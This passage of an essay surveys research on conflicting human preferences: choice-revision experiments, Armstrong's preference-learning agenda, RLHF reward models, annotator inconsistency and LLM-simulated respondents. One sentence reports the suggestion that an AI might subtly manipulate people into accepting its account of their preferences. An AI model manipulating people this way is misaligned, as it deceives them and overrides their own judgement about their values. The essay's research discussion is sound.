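Many of these experiments test the independence principle, the principle that whatever two options have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them. Maurice Allais devised a problem with two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. This breaks the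 principle, because the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both.

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky let people reconsider such choices after reading an argument for the other side. Some changed their minds, but violations of the principle persisted. In a second experiment, people read arguments for both sides before choosing, so they had no earlier answer to revise. They found the argument against the principle more convincing, yet most of them followed the principle in Allais's problem. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call this result puzzling. It is also a problem for settling a conflict by asking people, because their choices did not match their opinion of the principle.

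Benjamin and colleagues ran an experiment that used no arguments. They asked 596 students to imagine investing for retirement and to make 37 choices between plans, which were presented in seven ways. One screen might show a plan's risks as a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, while another screen gave the overall odds of 25%. When a student chose differently on two such screens, the experimenters showed both choices together and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Students who said the choices should match could then settle on either plan, change their minds and keep both answers, or swap them.

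Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. They made their answers match in 46% of the conflicts they saw and left the rest unresolved. They resolved circular choices more often, replacing them with a ranking 73% of the time. Conflicts fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start of the first visit to 8.4% at the end of the second. On average, the revisions favoured riskier plans.

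In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people whether they accepted certain rules for making choices before giving them a chance to break those rules. Under one rule, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is unavailable. For each of six rules, 110 participants decided whether to let the experimenters apply it for them or to make the choice themselves. On average, about 85% accepted any given rule. They then made 33 choices between gambles with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked gambles that often lead people to break the rules. Participants who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

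When a participant's choices broke a rule they had accepted, the experimenters showed them the rule and the choices on one screen. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or do nothing. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of conflicts, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the rule and the choices unchanged in 37%.

How often people changed their choices depended heavily on the rule. They did so in 78% of conflicts with the rule about removing C, but in only 34% of conflicts with independence. The most popular rule, which 90% accepted, was to take a gamble that offers better chances of a high prize at every level. People who broke it changed their choices only 29% of the time and left the conflict unresolved 49% of the time.

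### Correcting a mistake or tidying up

People who are shown two of their conflicting answers may change one just to look consistent to the researcher. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure this by also showing people pairs of choices that already matched. Students changed those only 1.9% of the time, so being asked to reconsider rarely led them to revise on its own. But a matching pair contains no inconsistency to be embarrassed about, so the comparison can't separate students who saw a mistake from students who just wanted to get rid of a conflict.

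Better evidence comes from the one kind of conflict that didn't decline. Some students chose differently at a later stage of a plan depending on whether they themselves had turned down a safe option earlier. These conflicts occurred in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. If students had been resolving every inconsistency they saw, these conflicts should have declined like the others.

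Students' final choices on the two visits agreed 72.2% of the time, up from 68.1% for their first choices. Agreement would not have risen if students had made their answers match by copying one of the two at random. The increase suggests that they moved slightly towards a settled preference.

The corrections also didn't last very well. The average number of sets of circular choices per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first visit, but was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, so they couldn't just repeat their corrected answers. Students still started with fewer conflicts than on the first visit, and Benjamin and colleagues think they had probably learned to try harder to avoid inconsistencies.

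When the students revised a choice, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both replies as support for the revised answer, since deliberation may have helped students understand their preferences. But the second reply also suggests that questioning can create the values it is supposed to find, which Armstrong tried to avoid by keeping his questions short.

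Nielsen and Rehbeck tested for pressure by offering people the opposite of each rule as well. The opposite of the rule about removing C, for example, requires someone who picks A from all three options to pick B when only A and B are left. Only 11% of participants, on average, accepted one of these opposites. The table shows what people did when their choices broke a rule they had accepted, including in a later online experiment with 500 people that focused on independence:

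| Rule the person had accepted | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people were much more willing to change their choices to follow a sensible rule than to follow its opposite, which is hard to explain by pressure alone. Online, they changed their choices equally often to follow independence and its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention, and independence is also the most complicated of the six rules. Either way, those revisions are very weak evidence of whether people endorse independence.

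The online results give another reason for doubt. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%. People who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the rule in 30%. If people changed their choices because they had come to understand the rule, the careful thinkers should have done so more often.

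Keeping both answers isn't always a considered decision either. In the laboratory, people left their first conflict with a rule unresolved 31% of the time and their last one 40% of the time, but that difference could be due to chance. In a version where they had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of accepting a rule, and so faced more conflicts, the rate rose from 33% for the first conflict to 65% for the last, probably because many of them were tired of resolving conflicts.

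Later studies differ on how often people regard their violations as mistakes. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports that concerns about bias in Nielsen and Rehbeck's method are justified, and classifies nearly 70% of clear-cut violations as intentional. In *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, people accepted the rules less often than Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, and those who broke a rule were more likely to keep their choice and drop the rule.

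A revision is therefore good evidence of a corrected mistake when the rule is simple and people rarely revise to fit its opposite. Someone who chose A over B, B over C and C over A, and is glad to have this pointed out, is probably correcting a mistake when they revise. The woman's conflict is less like this, because she can see that her two answers conflict without having a principle for deciding which one to give up.

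### Reflection among philosophers

Skill at thinking about such conflicts may not be enough to resolve them reliably. Professional philosophers are a good test, since they spend years comparing cases and looking for irrelevant differences. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other academics versions of the disease problem and of dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The wording and order of the cases influenced philosophers at least as much as they influenced the other academics.

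Schwitzgebel and Cushman also made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they specialised in the issue, or among those who reported having a stable opinion beforehand. The last result is the most worrying for anyone relying on the person's own view, because reporting a stable opinion didn't mean that someone had one.

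Reflection can help, though. Benjamin and colleagues describe two studies in which people wrote down reasons before answering a problem about lives saved or lost. In one study the effect of the wording disappeared, and in the other it shrank. They also warn that explaining their reasoning makes people worse at some tasks, including some decisions that depend on feelings. The philosophers' training alone didn't remove the effect of wording, but they might have done better with the students' procedure, because seeing one's own two answers on a screen is easier than imagining another description of a case.

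### Preferences about preferences

In the experiments with gambles, people who revised an answer replaced it completely. Armstrong gives people's opinions of their own answers a more limited role. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on, such as wanting to be more generous. In his plan for combining someone's preferences into one utility function, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of ordinary preferences before the AI adds them up. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* summarises the method as sorting preferences by level and working from the top down.

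Suppose the woman's sympathy for the tribe has a weight of 5, and her worry about extending the law to another species has a weight of 6. The total is then 1 against the law. Now suppose she also wishes, with a weight of 2, that she were less suspicious of unfamiliar creatures. If that wish lowers the weight of her worry to 4, the total favours the law by 1. A weaker wish might not have changed the result. Armstrong doesn't want a vague desire to meet some formal standard to overrule a strong love for a particular person.

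Armstrong isn't very troubled by contradictions at the lower level, because he thinks a compromise is almost always possible. He imagines an altruist with murderous tendencies who combines charity work with aggressive online gaming. That works for someone who can do both, but a legislator voting on the tribe's rights may have to choose one side. He would also generally give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, since people's usual concepts may not apply there. Even if the woman held her answers about living Neanderthals strongly, they might then count for less than her answers about her neighbours.

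Armstrong works through the method in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins, and the strength of its answers varies when the same question is worded differently. On average, it prefers a cube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin by 20, the right bin to the floor by 12, and the floor to the wrong bin by 12. These strengths conflict because the last two add up to 24, not 20.

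Let *v* be the value of putting a cube in the right bin and −*v* the value of putting it in the wrong one, with the floor at zero. Armstrong's compromise is the *v* that minimises

20(2*v* − 20)² + 2 × 12(*v* − 12)²

Each bracket measures how far the compromise is from one of the robot's stated strengths, and stronger preferences count for more. The minimum is at *v* = 10.46. For eggs, which the robot cares less about, the weights are 17, 9 and 9, and the same calculation gives 8.60.

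The robot also has meta-preferences. One is that cubes and eggs should matter equally. It has a weight of 1, so it moves each weight one point towards equality, which leaves 19, 11 and 11 for cubes and 18, 10 and 10 for eggs. Another, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter. It eliminates the robot's preferences about the conveyor belt, which have weights of 2 and 1. Stronger ones would have survived with less weight, even though the robot disapproved of them.

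### Counting unstable preferences for less

The robot can also have a preference about how to combine its preferences. In Armstrong's example, it wants the weight of each preference reduced by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the robot's answers spread around their average. If the answers are 8 and 12 equally often, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so the weight falls to 8. In the sorting example, this penalty lowers the value of a correctly sorted cube from about 9.8 to 9, and that of an egg from about 9.2 to 8.4. The final utility function mixes the penalised and unpenalised results according to how strongly the robot wants the penalty, compared with a default weight for the standard method.

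Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the penalty. After 100 independent answers averaging 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the uncertainty about the average is about 0.2 (2 divided by the square root of 100). The penalty still subtracts 2, and would even after a million answers. So it makes sense only if fluctuation itself is a reason to care less about a preference.

A person may sometimes want a preference to count for less because it fluctuates. Someone whose enthusiasm for buying a boat comes and goes, for example, might reasonably give it less weight than a steady wish to see their children. But if the AI can trace the changes to something the person considers irrelevant, such as hunger, correcting for the hunger would be better than penalising the preference, because the penalty is the same whether hunger makes the person overstate the preference or understate it.

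The penalty can also erase something the person cares about deeply. Suppose half the possible questions make the woman think of a family, and she favours rights for the tribe with a strength of 8, while the other half make her think of the courts, and she opposes those rights with a strength of 4. Her average is 2 in favour, with a standard deviation of 6. Weights can't go below zero, so the penalty reduces hers to zero, the same weight as for someone who didn't care what happened to the tribe.

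If the AI instead treats her sympathy and her worry about the courts as two preferences, each is perfectly stable, so the penalty leaves them at 8 and 4, and together they favour rights. The result therefore depends on how the AI groups her answers, which Armstrong leaves to machine learning. A penalty for instability is safe only after someone has checked that the instability doesn't come from a conflict between two stable values.

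A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* would keep even an overruled preference, at a very low weight, rather than discard it. The preference could then still matter later, when the other considerations are evenly balanced. This doesn't help much if the preference was important and only looked weak because the person was torn.

### Rewording the question about which answer to keep

The woman's decision about which answer to keep can also depend on how the question is worded. Asking "Would you really deny rights to those parents and children?" encourages her to keep her yes, while asking "Did you really mean to change the law for another species?" encourages her to keep her no. If she responds differently to the two, she needs another question to choose between those responses, and that question can also be worded in two ways.

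Asking a person to resolve a conflict between her answers need not lead to an endless series of questions. If she gives the same answer under every fair wording of the second question, there is no conflict left for a third to resolve. Researchers can check this by varying how they present the conflict. Benjamin and colleagues randomised which of a student's two choices appeared at the top of the screen, and a fuller test would vary the question's wording too.

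Even if the wording always has some influence, that influence may shrink with repeated questioning. The violin buyer offered 5 without the word "handmade" and 7 with it. Suppose an observer shows them both prices and asks which one they stand by. They might say 5.8 under one wording and 6.2 under another, which reduces the gap from 2 to 0.4. If another round also reduced the gap to a fifth of its size, the difference would be 0.08, which would rarely affect whether they should buy.

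But the gap may not shrink, as the philosophers show, and a yes-or-no question about rights has no middle answer. A person's answers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. The violin was worth 7 if the buyer valued craftsmanship and 5 if the word misled them. A buyer who compromises on 6 is wrong in both cases, even if they give the same answer every time.

The reply also assumes that an answer given after seeing the conflict should outrank the two that came before. That is a normative assumption, and asking the person whether they accept it raises the same problem again. Armstrong stops the regress by ordering meta-preferences so that each applies only to those below it, and by combining the ones at the top with a standard method, which the designers have to supply. He admits that this leaves a problem with preferences that refer to themselves, such as "all simple meta-preferences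 should count for less", which is itself simple.

Armstrong expects that if an AI tells people what they really prefer, they will almost inevitably say no. He thinks they would mainly be objecting to having values imposed on them, and suggests letting them help construct the AI's account of their preferences. He also suggests that if this account seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to manipulate people subtly into accepting it. The AI could then no longer treat their agreement as evidence that it had understood them.

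## How AI systems learn from and predict conflicting answers

Chatbot developers collect people's preferences on a huge scale, but they rarely ask anyone about conflicting answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score that predicts how much people will like it. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

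A typical reward model receives the prompt, the replies and the choice, but not the time of day, the order of the replies or how tired the annotator was. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of preferences that shift as someone labels many replies in a row. The model treats each label as independent, so it can account for the shift only as noise.

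Answers that change with the order of the responses sometimes do little harm to a reward model. In an experiment in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), annotators saw one response at a time, compared it with the one before, and preferred the current response 70% of the time. Suppose someone would choose response A over response B 73% of the time if order made no difference, and coming second helps a response as much as it did in that experiment. They will then choose A 86% of the time when it comes second and 54% when it comes first. If the order is random and nobody records it, the reward model learns from data in which A is chosen 70% of the time on average. It slightly underestimates the preference for A but still ranks A first.

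### Ranking by Borda count

The harm can be greater when an unrecorded factor affects some options more than others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls any such factor hidden context. It could be the date, the annotator's identity or the standard they were applying. The paper proves that if every pair of options comes up equally often, a reward model trained in the usual way ranks the options by Borda count, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others.

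Suppose a person ranks three replies A, B, C in 60% of contexts and B, C, A in the other 40%. This table shows how often each reply wins:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The person chooses A over each rival most of the time, but B wins the most comparisons overall because it always beats C. A reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices scores B 0.31 points above A, and C 1.24 points below A. It therefore predicts that the person will choose B over A 58% of the time, when they actually choose A over B 60% of the time. C isn't the person's favourite in any context, yet A would have come first if the developers had left C out.

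B might still be the better reply. If A is slightly better than B in most contexts and much worse in the rest, B is better on average. But comparisons don't record how much better one option is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the options' average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. For example, the woman who favoured rights for the tribe with strength 8 in half of contexts and opposed them with strength 4 in the rest was in favour on average. Someone with the strengths swapped would be against on average but make the same choices.

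The reward model will still rank options by their average value if hidden context changes each option's value by an independent random amount drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. The phrase "another species" doesn't meet this condition, because it might change what someone says about Neanderthals but not what they say about violins.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should learn a distribution of possible scores for each option. One version learns the distribution's average and spread. Another assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list. In both, the predicted chance that someone chooses option A over option B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Training adjusts the distributions to fit the recorded choices.

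The version with a fixed list could fit the example exactly. It would give A the highest score 60% of the time and the lowest 40% of the time, and give B and C steady scores in between, with B above C. A's wide spread suggests that some unrecorded factor affects how the person judges it.

The spread doesn't identify the factor causing the variation, and the model can assign the spread to the wrong option. A's value might stay fixed while B and C become more or less valuable together. This would produce the same choices as a change in A's value, but the model draws each score separately, so it can't represent B and C changing together and would attribute the variation to A.

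Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The models weren't told which standard applied. With the version that learns an average and a spread, the replies themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on the helpfulness half and 77% when it trained only on the harmlessness half. The figure fell to 53% when the model trained on both, which showed that the model was missing information that affected the annotators' choices.

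Using the distributions also reduced errors on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful reply from a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves gave the harmful reply the higher score for 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that ranked each reply by a score near the bottom of its range put the harmful reply first for 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

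Caution makes sense when a reply might be harmful, but this rule penalises any option with an unstable score, so it has the same drawback as the penalty in Armstrong's toy model.

Researchers can also record the context and give it to the reward model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to their own past questions, where only one reply in each pair used facts about them. A reward model that took those facts into account correctly predicted 73% of people's strong preferences, compared with 60% for a language model acting as a judge. This works for facts that researchers think to collect, but they cannot record every influence on an answer.

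### Ratings against rankings

Answers can also conflict when the feedback format changes. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked annotators to rate single replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose the better of two replies. When the researchers converted the ratings into rankings, these disagreed with the direct choices on about 59% of 500 pairs.

Most of that disagreement involved ties. For 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The formats produced different winners for only 14% of the pairs, about a third of those where both produced a winner.

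The format may not have caused even these reversals. The researchers collected the two kinds of feedback independently, so a reversal may be a disagreement between two people. One annotator's choice between two replies matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called it a tie. Ratings and rankings agreed 63% of the time under the same scoring. So the two formats disagreed about as often as annotators disagreed with each other.

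Annotators' explanations for a few conflicts suggest that the feedback format matters. In one case, annotators who compared two replies preferred the denser one and found the other dull. But when annotators rated the replies separately, they marked the denser one down because it seemed not to follow the instructions.

The choice of format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared these picks with replies from a reference model, the picks based on rankings won 45% of the time and those based on ratings won 39%. When people rated the replies instead, the picks based on ratings did slightly better.

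### Repeated and reworded questions in feedback data

Distributional and personalised reward models still assume that annotators' answers express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of these answers don't. They accept that developers could model noise in more detail, but point out that an annotator with no view needs different treatment from one whose view depends on the wording.

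Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which an annotator had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers conclude that the annotator had no real attitude in 25 of the 44 cases and had constructed a preference on the spot in 14. These labels depend on the researchers' judgement of the content, including their assumption that nobody has a stable preference about a greeting.

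The researchers also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Both requests are dangerous, but maximising power sounds more like an ordinary engineering goal, so the annotator may have thought the requests had different purposes.

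The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. But the scale could explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to give two ratings 15 points apart and so will look consistent. Removing inconsistent annotators would then also remove many people with moderate views.

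A small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used choices instead of scores. Ten people judged the same pairs of replies again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had originally called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. One would expect stronger preferences to be more stable, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

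The researchers then kept only the strong preferences for their reward model. This probably gives cleaner data, but it removes the cases where a person's reasons are closely balanced, which is where Armstrong expected conflicts to be informative.

Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal which choices to trust. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a version of the trick clipboard experiment in which 50 annotators chose between AI replies. The researchers secretly swapped some of the choices, and the annotators missed 91% of 200 swaps. Some of their explanations still fitted the reply they had originally chosen, so they may have remembered something of their first judgement without noticing the swap.

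### A model of how people compare options

When we know why answers conflict, a better model of how people choose can help. Suppose 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% prefer a trip to London, both with free coffee. Adding a trip to London without coffee might raise the share who choose London with coffee to 40%. The Bradley–Terry model can't explain this, because in that model adding an option can't increase another option's share unless the scores change.

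In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (2024), De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues use a theory in which a person's values stay the same, but the person has only a rough idea of what each option is worth. The person therefore also compares options feature by feature, sometimes making mistakes, and chooses the option that seems best given all this evidence. For example, London with coffee clearly beats London without it, which counts as some evidence that London with coffee is a good trip.

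Exact calculations with this theory are too slow for preference learning, so the researchers trained neural networks, called CRCS ("computationally rational choice surrogate"), to approximate them. In an extended version, LC-CRCS, the typical value of one feature in a set of options can also change how much weight another feature gets. For example, people might care more about reviews when choosing among expensive hotels.

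The researchers compared both versions with Bradley–Terry and two of its variants on people's choices among hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. In three of the four datasets, LC-CRCS was best or joint best at predicting choices it hadn't trained on. On cars, the best model was LCL, a variant of Bradley–Terry that learns how the set of options changes people's choices, though its lead over CRCS could have been due to chance.

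The voting districts gave a more direct test of whether the models had identified the judgements behind people's choices. Some participants chose the more compact of two districts, and small groups ranked larger sets of districts. The researchers used each model to predict the rankings from the choices, and measured the match on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Bradley–Terry scored 0.16, LCL 0.29 and CRCS 0.62. But compactness is a judgement about shape, so this doesn't show that CRCS would be as good at identifying what people value.

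CRCS also predicted choices well from few answers. The researchers simulated interviews with 75 people by revealing their recorded choices one at a time, up to 25 per person. After every question, both versions of CRCS predicted the remaining choices better than the competing methods did. But 25 answers is far more than the one or two that Armstrong thought an AI could get about a new subject. CRCS also accounts only for the effects of the available options, not for wording or time of day.

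### Correcting one answer from many others

If an AI system can ask only one or two questions about the violin, it has to learn from the person's prices for lamps, books and chairs instead. Armstrong's method assumes that people don't have a completely separate set of quirks for each object.

If those other prices are usually 2 higher in the evening than their daily average, the system corrects an evening offer of 8 for the violin to 6.

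This estimate is more accurate when the evening effect varies less from object to object. If the effect's standard deviation is *s* and the violin is a typical object, the correction reduces the average squared error from 2² + *s*² to *s*². When *s* is 0.5, the error falls from 4.25 to 0.25. When *s* is 3, it falls only from 13 to 9, so the estimate for the violin is still imprecise.

The system also has to learn what kind of pattern it is. An evening rise from 6 to 8 could mean that the person adds 2 to every price or raises every price by a third. Both rules correct the violin's price to 6. But if the person offers 800 for a piano in the evening, one rule corrects it to 798 and the other to 600. Prices for other cheap and expensive objects would show which rule fits better.

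A correction can make things worse if the object is unusual. Someone who plays music every evening may have a good reason to want a violin more then, even though they also overvalue lamps and chairs in the evening for no reason. Subtracting 2 would remove part of a real preference.

This is a serious problem for one-step hypotheticals, because Armstrong chose questions unlike those a person has already answered. An AI system could learn how the phrase "another species" affects the woman's answers about chimpanzees and dolphins, and that she supports rights for every human group and opposes them for every animal. But if she thinks of Neanderthals partly as people and partly as another species, a thousand consistent answers about humans and animals won't show which category she would use for Neanderthals.

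### Simulated respondents

Language models can be used to predict answers to questions nobody has asked. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. The work has since been rerun with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each person spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer about their life and views. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used US survey, and answered them again about two weeks later.

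The researchers gave the language model information about a person and asked it to answer as that person would. They removed the questions they wanted it to predict. This table shows how often each method matched the person's first answer:

| Method | Matched the person's answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
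| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. By that measure, the best simulation without extra training scores 0.92 (72.8 divided by 79.5), compared with 0.75 for always giving the sample's most common answer. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a score of 0.88 for another set of simulations, built from the survey answers of 2,058 Americans.

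The simulations were much worse at predicting choices in games with real money. None of them predicted people's choices more closely than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Three of the paper's authors have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

Most of the survey questions were about familiar subjects, such as politics, religion and family. The interviews contained a direct answer to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. An interview about someone's life would probably contain less that helps predict their answer to a question about living Neanderthals.

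### Whether simulations reproduce a person's conflicts

The people in this study changed about one answer in five over two weeks. A simulation can be very accurate without reproducing any of those changes. Suppose the woman says yes to a question 80% of the time. A simulation that always says yes will match her answer 80% of the time, while one that also says yes at random 80% of the time will match it only 68% of the time. Scoring simulations by accuracy therefore favours the one that never contradicts itself. Such a simulation could even match a person's answers more often than the person repeats them.

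The simulations seem to have answered more consistently than the people did. On questions with ordered answers, people's responses two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.76. Park and colleagues also ran the simulations twice and used the results to correct for random variation in both people and simulations. That correction implies a correlation of roughly 0.95 or more between the simulations' two sets of answers.

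Probabilities would give a better test than single answers. In simulations of 200 people, Park and colleagues asked for a probability for each possible answer. If a simulation has captured a person's uncertainty, the person should change their answer more often on questions where the simulation's probabilities are close together. *Synthetic Personalities* recommends using data from survey panels that question the same people for years, which would provide many real changes of answer to compare.

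To test for wording effects, researchers must give people and their simulations the same two versions of a question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares the spread of answers that people and simulations give in experiments on biases in judgement. But the two spreads can match even if every individual prediction is wrong. If a new wording changes the answers of 30 people out of 100, it might change the simulated answers of 30 others.

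Language models are themselves sensitive to wording and format. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added distracting features to replies that a language model was judging. When the model compared two replies directly, this reversed its preference in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% when it scored each reply separately. A model that is imitating a person may show the same weaknesses.

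When Park and colleagues repeated five psychology experiments with the simulations, the effects were typically about five times as large as in people, even when the simulations used both interviews and surveys. The effects were about eight times as large when the simulations used only demographic facts. These experiments changed the situation that participants read about, such as whether someone had caused harm on purpose, so they didn't test equivalent wordings. But if simulations exaggerate wording effects too, a simulated person who answers a repeated question too consistently could still change answers too much when the question is reworded.

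That would make simulated conflicts misleading. Suppose a change of wording would alter a real person's answers to 10 questions out of 100, but alters their simulation's answers to 30, including 5 of those 10. An observer who took every simulated conflict for a real one would be wrong about 25 of the 30.

Researchers could estimate the model's own contribution by giving it both wordings without any information about the person. Park and colleagues compared single answers in a similar way. Simulations from demographic facts matched this generic model's answers 75% of the time and the real person's 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they matched the generic model's answers 64% of the time and the person's 73%. Comparing changes of answer in this way would show whether a simulated conflict depends on anything the model knows about the person. It couldn't show that the conflict comes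 entirely from the model, because a wording that affects the generic model might affect most people in the same way.
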